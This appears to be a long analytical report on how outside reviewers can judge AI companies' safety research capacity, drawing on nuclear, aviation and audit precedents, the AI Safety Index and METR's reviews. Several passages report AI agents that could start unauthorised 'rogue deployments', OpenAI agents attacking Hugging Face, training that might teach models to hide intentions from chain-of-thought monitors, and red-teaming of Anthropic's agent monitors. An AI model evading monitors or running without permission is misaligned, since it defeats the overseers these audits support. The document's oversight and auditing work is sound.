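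The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, examined its own part in this in its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002). The task force found that outside reviewers had missed the damage despite seeing many of the signs. NRC inspectors had looked at individual symptoms of leakage during routine inspections. In spring 2000 the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant learned of acid deposits on the lid, but he didn't tell his supervisor or follow it up. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists other clues, including filters clogged with acid and corrosion particles. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team had concluded that evidence of corrosion had been present since at least 1998.

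Nobody recognized that the symptoms were connected. Managers at the NRC's regional office were concentrating on other plants under closer supervision, and the plant's assessments of its own safety performance were ineffective.

An untested assumption also contributed. In 1993 the industry had argued that if acid corroded a reactor lid, staff would notice on their inspection rounds well before it became dangerous. The NRC agreed, and didn't check for itself whether the plants' programmes for controlling acid corrosion worked. Davis-Besse had never implemented its programme effectively. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own review body, later concluded in a confidential report that the damage came from putting production ahead of safety.

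The regulator deserves some credit for the discovery. The workers found the hole by luck, but they were repairing nozzles because the NRC had asked plants like this one to inspect them. The plant's owner had wanted to wait until a scheduled shutdown in the spring, and agreed to an earlier date only after the NRC began preparing an order to close the plant. The NRC's demand to inspect a specific part led to the discovery of a problem that years of routine inspection had missed.

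These inspections concerned equipment and operations rather than research, but a reviewer of a safety team could easily make the same mistake. They might learn that a senior researcher has left, that requests for chips take a month, and that nobody answered a memo about a new model. Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, and three reviewers might each learn only one of them.

### The expert panel on Boeing

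In 2020, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety management after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. A panel began the review in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its members came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, labour unions and other aerospace companies, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on seven surveys, held over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites.

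FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* found that Boeing's written safety procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks. A reviewer who had read only the documents could therefore have passed the company. But employees described procedures and training that changed constantly, and confusion about their own role in them. The panel also observed a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and the rest of the organisation.

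The report's most relevant findings for a safety team concern Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In the press coverage, Koenig (2024) wrote that these employees question whether they can raise problems without fear of retaliation. The official report supports this but is fairer to Boeing, which had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the management of these employees. The panel found that some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and about whom to furlough first. A safety researcher who might have to object to a launch is in much the same position, especially if the manager who wants the launch also influences the researcher's pay.

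The panel diagnosed the problem, but only after two crashes had made it clear where to look, and more serious quality problems became public while it was working. Interviews also can't establish how often managers punished anyone. That may not matter much for this purpose, since an employee who expects punishment will keep quiet whether or not it would have come. In September 2024 the regulator announced that it agreed with all 53 recommendations in FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), 44 of them for Boeing alone. It promised to track each one to completion, though changing how a large company treats people who object is much harder than agreeing with a recommendation.

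### Audits that produce comfort

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual. Auditors often can't judge an organisation's work directly, so they check the systems that control it, because those systems leave a trail of documents. Organisations learn to produce the documents. The audit then reassures people, although few of them know what it could have detected. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more audits. Power thought that staff might keep the audit away from their real work, which is close to decoupling, or reshape the work to suit the auditor, which could be worse.

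Power's argument fits the English teaching reviews well, and also the NRC's reliance on corrosion programmes that it hadn't verified. In the teaching reviews, departments wrote aims they were sure to meet, and Williams's agency declared that the results proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that higher education was generally in very good condition. But the argument fits other cases badly. The hospital inspections had a real effect on patients, though small and brief, and firms that reported their own violations did improve. The Boeing panel reassured nobody. After finding that the system existed, its members went on to ask employees whether it worked.

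The risk that Power describes depends on how many weak organisations a review catches. If 30 of 100 safety teams are ceremonial, and a review passes all 70 serious teams and 27 of the ceremonial ones, the chance that a passing team is ceremonial is 27 ÷ 97, or about 28 percent, compared with 30 percent before the review. The public would have learned almost nothing, but all 97 teams could advertise that they passed. If the review had caught 20 of the 30 ceremonial teams, the chance would be 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 percent.

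A review may fail few organisations because most of them are good, so a low failure rate doesn't prove that the review is a ritual. The English reviewers failed 0.8 percent of departments, and nobody knows how many deserved to fail. But a review that catches few weak teams does harm if people treat a pass as proof that a team is good, because regulators and journalists may stop asking questions. An auditor could check beforehand how well a panel detects problems by inserting known ones, such as a few mislabelled computing jobs, into the records it will sample and counting how many the panel finds.

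### Features worth copying

The best-supported feature is the use of raw records made before anyone knew about the review. Neither coaching nor the extra effort people make under observation can change them. But Davis-Besse shows that collecting them isn't enough. One panel member should put every delay, departure and unanswered warning on a single timeline, and have the authority to ask for more when the pattern looks bad.

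Unannounced visits only prevent preparation before the inspectors arrive. Surprise would have stopped departments from sending bad lecturers away for a fortnight, but it didn't stop hospital staff from trying harder during the inspection. An AI company is very unlikely to allow unannounced visits, and the panel doesn't need them. It can agree the week of the visit in advance and wait until the morning it arrives to name the people, projects and computing jobs it wants to see.

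The case for private interviews, such as those the NIH boards hold with trainees, rests mainly on common sense and examples like Boeing, not on experiments comparing them with interviews held in front of a manager. Surveys are a useful addition because they reach people the panel has no time to meet and let the panel compare managers' answers with everyone else's.

Repeat visits matter because good behaviour fades. Mortality returned to normal as soon as the hospital inspectors left, and the NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner of Davis-Besse had dealt with the organisational problems behind the corrosion. But the English departments also got better at passing over the years. A panel that asks the same questions every year will mostly measure how well the company has learned to answer them, so it should change the questions and draw a new sample each time.

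## What can be learned from public information?

Outsiders can use public information to identify a company that does hardly any safety research. They can learn much less from it about whether a company with a large safety team gives that team what it needs. They mostly rely on a public report card, companies' answers to questionnaires, and counts of papers, staff and job advertisements.

### The AI Safety Index

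The closest thing to a public assessment of developers is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and gave it to seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

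Each expert graded the domains they knew about, from A+ (4.3 points) down to F (zero), and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades. Like an academic review, this process has a panel and a published report, but nobody visits the companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

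Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and two members had left the panel and one had joined in the meantime. (Another page of the same edition gives the 2.28 as a C+.)

Safety research is part of the existential safety domain, which has four indicators: a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The table shows the grades for this domain in the last three editions and two other pieces of evidence from the latest edition.

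| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Survey answer about safety teams, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D | D+ | 46 | Several teams, no staff number |
| OpenAI | F | D | D+ | 28 | Eight subteams and projects, no staff number |
| Google DeepMind | D− | D | D | 40 | Left blank |
| Meta | F | F | F | 9 | Names of teams, no staff number |
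| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | F | F | 4 | No survey returned |
| Z.ai | F | F | F | 0 | One team, "10+" technical staff |
| xAI | F | F | F | 0 | No survey returned |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | 0 | No survey returned |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0 | No survey returned |

The grading scale behind Anthropic's D+ in this domain mostly describes plans. A D stands for a weak strategy with vague ideas about how to keep AI under control, so the grade doesn't mean that the reviewers thought Anthropic's research was poor. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the top three companies had an explicit strategy, and they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. A company with excellent researchers and no plan could therefore get the same grade as a company with mediocre researchers and a partial one.

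A company can also lose credit for information sharing by disagreeing with the institute. Two of the ten indicators in that category are whether the company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

### What companies wrote about their teams

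The survey has 35 questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five companies returned it and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Nine questions deal with safety practices, frameworks and teams, but only one of these is about teams. That question asks for each team's name, mission and approximate number of technical staff, and asks companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. None of the nine asks how much computing power the researchers get or what managers do with their findings.

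Only Z.ai gave a staff count. OpenAI wrote that it has "multiple teams focused primarily on technical AI safety research", named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic's answer was similar, with links to its teams' web pages. Neither company said how its staff were split between product safety and longer-term research, although the question asked for that.

The survey's list for OpenAI starts with Preparedness, a team whose disputed end came in the same month the institute published the survey. The survey can't help settle the dispute because it doesn't show, even roughly, how many people were on the team.

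The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly higher grades for safety frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams. Z.ai describes its team's work as immediate product safety, such as filtering and preventing jailbreaks. The reviewers had little evidence of whether this work protects users well. Meyer and Rowan would have expected a safety department to earn credit in this way.

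The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reveal little about changes in a developer's safety team. The summer edition advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". Over the following year, OpenAI's grade for existential safety rose from F to D+. OpenAI may have rebuilt the capacity, but it gave no staff number in either of the next two surveys, so nobody outside can check.

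Companies do publish some large funding figures. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The money is for curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience", and the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. Some of it will pay for safety research, but the figure doesn't show how much OpenAI's own safety researchers receive.

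Grants to outsiders are easier to check, because the recipients can confirm them. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. But such grants are a poor guide to conditions inside the company. The Future of Life Institute also lists $10 million in Superalignment grants that OpenAI offered outside researchers in 2023, but OpenAI's own Superalignment team was short of computing power, by Kahn's account.

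### The Hiroshima Process reports

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. One part of the questionnaire covers research and investment in AI safety.

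A Hiroshima report is much like the self-assessment that a university department writes before a review, but no panel then compares the answers with internal records or interviews the researchers. A company can answer the questions on research in general terms, without giving a budget, a number of staff or a share of computing power. Readers can look up any papers and grants that it mentions, but they can't check whether the people who wrote the papers had enough chips or whether the company used the results.

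The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for submitting a report, as one of its indicators of information sharing. That is a reasonable way to measure openness, but it isn't evidence of research capacity. The OECD published a synthesis of the first reports in September 2025, which lets readers compare what companies claim about managing risk. The reports would be much more useful if they had to include a few figures, such as the number of full-time safety researchers and the share of computing power used for safety research, narrowly defined. An auditor could check these figures later, even if nobody did at first.

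### Counting papers

The paper counts in the table are based on a list that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for his website AI Lab Watch, covering papers up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended the list to the end of May 2026 and added companies he hadn't covered. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, and leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and on making models more capable. Because Stein-Perlman and the institute each decided which papers met these criteria, a change from one year to the next may partly reflect differences in their judgment.

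Someone who only counted papers could also miss a loss of safety researchers. The list has 2 OpenAI papers from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 9 from 2025, so the count was highest in the year when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and many of its safety researchers left. One likely reason is that papers appear months after the work, so some of the 2024 papers came from people who were leaving. OpenAI may also have had other productive teams.

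Counting authors instead of papers would distinguish a project by three people from a project by forty. But it would also include people who don't work for the company. Anthropic, for example, runs a fellowship in which its staff mentor outside researchers for four months, and a fellow's name on a joint paper could be mistaken for an employee's. The engineers who keep the experiments running may not be listed as authors.

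### Counting people

The best-known estimate of safety staff comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March. Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and called her figures a rough estimate. According to a summary on Mentat, an anonymous website, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees, reportedly ranging from about 200 at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. These figures are second-hand, and Mentat notes that the column doesn't disclose how Olson counted.

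The estimated share of a company's staff who work on safety can vary several-fold depending on how safety work is defined. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees. Forty of them study how future models might deceive people, 60 test new models for dangerous abilities, 100 build filters for the company's products, and 100 deal with abusive users. The safety share is 1.3 percent if only the first group counts, 3.3 percent with the testers added, 6.7 percent with the filter builders as well, and 10 percent with all four groups. A critic could report the lowest figure and the company the highest without either being dishonest.

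In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves, including how useful it is.) About six months later, it answered the same question by reporting a single "Safety Center" with more than ten people. Z.ai may have lost half of its safety staff, or it may only have stopped counting the post-training team.

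The share of staff who work on safety also depends on how many other people the company employs. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If it still had 200 safety staff then, their share would be 2.5 percent, a little over half of what it was. That could still be a problem, since a larger company has more products to check, but it would be a different problem from a shrinking team.

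Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn are another possible source, but many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the job title "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they work on safety. Profiles can also stay out of date for months after someone changes teams.

Job advertisements are more recent, but they describe a company's plans. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined open roles at leading AI companies. In early March 2026, research made up 12 percent of the open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. The study also reports that OpenAI's 21 open roles for designing chips were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, around 50 of them in research.

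None of these figures separates safety research from research that makes models more capable. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one advertisement might lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet. The strong growth in sales roles shows that both companies were giving priority to sales when they hired, but not that either was cutting safety research.

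### Mistaking publications for capacity

A company that publishes a lot may still fail to act on what its researchers find. OpenAI's researchers have published work urging developers not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, because the model might learn to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done some of this while training models it later released. It said it had fixed the problem, which it described as limited, and had found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

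This was an accident, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting it. But in a count of publications, the warning and the disclosure would both count in the company's favor, and the total wouldn't show that the warning hadn't prevented the mistake. The missing monitoring that OpenAI admitted to after the attack on Hugging Face is a more serious case of the same kind.

A company that publishes no safety research may still do good work and keep it private for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or not wanting to publish instructions for an attack. Z.ai has no papers on the list, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it logs and analyses all internal use of its models and has an unpublished strategy for extreme risks. Nobody has verified this, and monitoring isn't the same as research. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

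Public evidence is most convincing when several weak signs point the same way. xAI has no papers on the list and, according to second-hand figures in Olson's column, two or three safety staff. In the winter survey, it answered "No" when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping the advanced AI it is trying to build controllable, and it didn't return the next survey. Together, these signs make it likely that xAI had little capacity for safety research in early 2026. If that is wrong, the company could easily correct it by publishing the names of its safety researchers and what they work on.

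## What have outside reviewers been allowed to see inside AI companies?

Since 2025, several AI companies have let outside reviewers read internal documents, test unreleased models and interview staff. None of the reviews described here aimed to judge a company's capacity for safety research, although in one the reviewers saw data on headcount and computing power that would have helped them do so.

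### Knowing what is missing

Reviewers can judge only what they see, so they need to know what the company has withheld. Suppose an auditor asks for 20 randomly chosen findings by a safety team, and the company withholds 8 as confidential. Managers never responded to 3 of the 12 findings the auditor reads, or 25 percent. Across all 20, the number without a response could be anything from 3 to 11, or 15 to 55 percent. The auditor can report that range only if they know about the missing 8. Otherwise, they will report 25 percent, which is more precise than the evidence supports.

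Redaction, or removing information from a report before publication, creates the same problem for readers. If the auditor sees all 20 findings but the company redacts 8, readers have to take the auditor's word for those 8. That is tolerable as long as the auditor can tell readers that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without verification.

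| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies; the conclusions mostly concern a particular system | The most that anyone had done; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
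| AAL-3 | Less again, though the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Judging research capacity would require at least an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-1 audit can establish how a model behaves, but not what share of computing power a safety team receives. The auditor would need allocation records, governance records and interviews.

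An AAL-2 audit would be more convincing if its findings were unfavorable to the company, because a company has little reason to forge records that make its safety team look under-resourced. It might well relabel computing jobs to make the team look well supplied. An AAL-2 auditor can't completely rule this out, although spot checks of the code would make it risky. Waiting for AAL-3 would be a mistake, since nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at that level.

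To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for the auditors. Evidence about research capacity should need less protection than evidence about training methods. A competitor could learn something from a developer's total computing power, but would learn much less from the percentage that goes to safety research.

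### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's arguments about how dangerous its models are. METR said that much of the evidence for the 2025 pilot was already in the public version. That evidence included test results, an alignment audit, the observed behaviour of deployed models and trials with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave. A reviewer could use it to judge whether some of Anthropic's safety research was sound, but not how many people had done the research or whether managers cared about the results.

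The February 2026 report included a section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

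METR's review is peer review of a safety analysis, so it comes closer to judging research quality than most outside work does. METR could also observe how Anthropic responded to criticism. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it published an updated review of the revised text alongside the original review. But one weak section doesn't show that a team is weak. Good researchers may have had only a week to write it, and METR wasn't trying to find out how much time they had.

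In March 2026 METR also described an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Because METR knows what it reported and when, an auditor of research capacity could check six months later which vulnerabilities Anthropic had fixed, who had decided to leave the others, and why. But this would only show how the company treats warnings from outsiders, which may be better or worse than how it treats warnings from its own researchers.

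The public version of the next risk report, from August 2026, left out details about how close AI had come to doubling Anthropic's pace of research. It said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic gave to METR, in which the company's central estimate was a speedup of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

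The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below two, but most people who read it would have imagined something like 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing without the private version.

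### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anybody's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI and how fast progress was going. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

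METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in public. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in this process. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without the public finding out, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked its private report and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because it depends on good relations with them.

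These concessions matter more in a review of research capacity than in one of rogue deployments. A claim that a safety team lacks influence is almost always unflattering and seldom easy to prove, so METR's approach would tend to filter it out. Investors and regulators would also want a capacity review largely to compare companies.

METR could have asked all four companies the same questions: who designed their internal monitoring, what those people requested, and what they got. Comparing the answers would have been valuable even if METR had identified the companies only by letters. But METR's stated aim was different, and it had a month to cover all four.

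A review like this also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding once those assumptions no longer hold. A March 2026 finding about who was responsible for catastrophic risk at OpenAI would have needed rechecking in August, after the dispute over the Preparedness team.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them only two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

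The three reviewers had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they say have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Mother Jones rightly takes this as a sign that the study was incomplete. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Still, the reviewers published these limitations themselves, so readers can judge how far to trust the result.

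The incident was an unusually good opportunity to study a safety team's influence, because OpenAI later admitted that monitoring had been missing. A reviewer could have asked who had raised the gap, when, with whom, and what the answer was. Three people had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total, which would have been enough to trace about 36 findings through the company's records at half a day each. But the reviewers were there to explain what the agents did and why. They spent their time on the agents' logs, which was the right choice for answering the public's most urgent question.

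### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most extensive published review so far, of Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. That comes to roughly 137 working days, against 18 at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the evidence covered four unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, and informal Slack polls of staff.

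METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. It estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI, and was confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute. In the polls, staff who used the strongest internal model reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That figure deserves little weight, because METR had warned in May that people answer such questions badly.

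According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the public version omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. It also included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

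Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

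That argument is strong for training methods but would be much weaker for most facts about a safety team. If Anthropic revealed that its safety researchers wait nine days for chips, no competitor could use that to build a better model. An auditor of research capacity should therefore agree with the company beforehand that it can't use the argument to remove such figures, though it could still use it to remove the content of the research.

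This review came closest to the evidence a capacity review needs. If the headcount and compute data were divided by team, METR could have calculated the share of each that went to safety, and in its fifteen interviews it could have asked safety researchers whether they got what they requested. The key questions listed in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* are about the pace of progress, and the published findings don't include a safety share. METR doesn't seem to have tried to establish one, and the data it saw may not have been divided by team.

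The findings are relevant to whether a safety team can keep up. Three training runs finished in about four months, so a team that needs ten weeks to study a model properly would still be working on one when the next was finished. Anthropic's safety researchers presumably work faster with AI too, but only a review of their work could establish how much faster.

### Two programmes for embedded evaluators

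In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a programme for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the idea in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt it too.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in that tier, with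 six staff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

OpenAI's programme has no tiers, and the four organisations work under different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December, with a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027. METR will choose its own priorities within one large training run, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. (Negotiations over editorial control, and the question of who funds evaluators, belong to the discussion of independence below.)

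The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI, where Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | About the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and documents for each assessor's task; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Material kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
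| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved; if others approach it, it must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation |
| Use of what staff say | METR can publish findings on Anthropic's practices | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent confirmation |
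| Veto over the report | None over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can question in public | Confidential information, though not from Apollo's reports merely because a finding is unfavourable; both assessors can explain the effect on their conclusions |
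| Disputes and full findings | METR can make its objections to redactions public | Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted findings |

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic's terms treat customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters lists them as things that METR can't see. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, lists them as things that Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. Anthropic ought to clear this up, because being unable to see information limits an auditor more than being unable to publish it.

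Nobody can yet tell how narrow Anthropic's redactions will be under these terms. McCandlish said that the November review was separate from the embedded programme, and in that review Anthropic could redact anything non-public. It removed whatever might help other developers go faster, a broader category than any of the three in the press accounts. If Anthropic removes as much from the embedded team's first report, its promise of narrow redactions will have meant little.

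#### The rule on what employees say

Apollo's terms restrict when it can publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees, which would matter a great deal to an audit of research capacity. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

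The rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a careful reviewer would look for confirmation anyway. It may do little harm for Apollo's own questions, because Apollo can often check a claim about a model by testing the model.

Suppose a junior researcher tells Apollo that her team waited six weeks for chips and that a director ignored two of its memos. The evidence would be in the computing queue and the director's inbox, but Apollo has access only to models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems, so it would have to ask OpenAI to attest that the complaint is true. That request would be awkward and might reveal who had complained. The panel that reviewed Boeing learned its most important facts from employees who feared retaliation, and under a similar rule it would have needed Boeing's permission to publish many of those facts.

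#### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the blog post announcing the programme, OpenAI wrote that reports from independent assessments can give people "a clearer view" of how laboratories manage risk, as quoted by ITPro. It added that the programme supports its commitments under a White House accord. The post also has sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure. To explain the programme's limits, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

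Most of the criticism is that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

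Von Arx's point about Slack is especially important for assessing research capacity. At OpenAI, a warning like the NASA engineers' emails would probably be in a Slack channel, and an assessor who read only formal documents would have no reason to think it existed. But staff might become guarded if they knew that outsiders were reading their channels. Letting assessors search for particular projects and dates might be a workable compromise.

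Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz is more positive. He considers all four organisations credible, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

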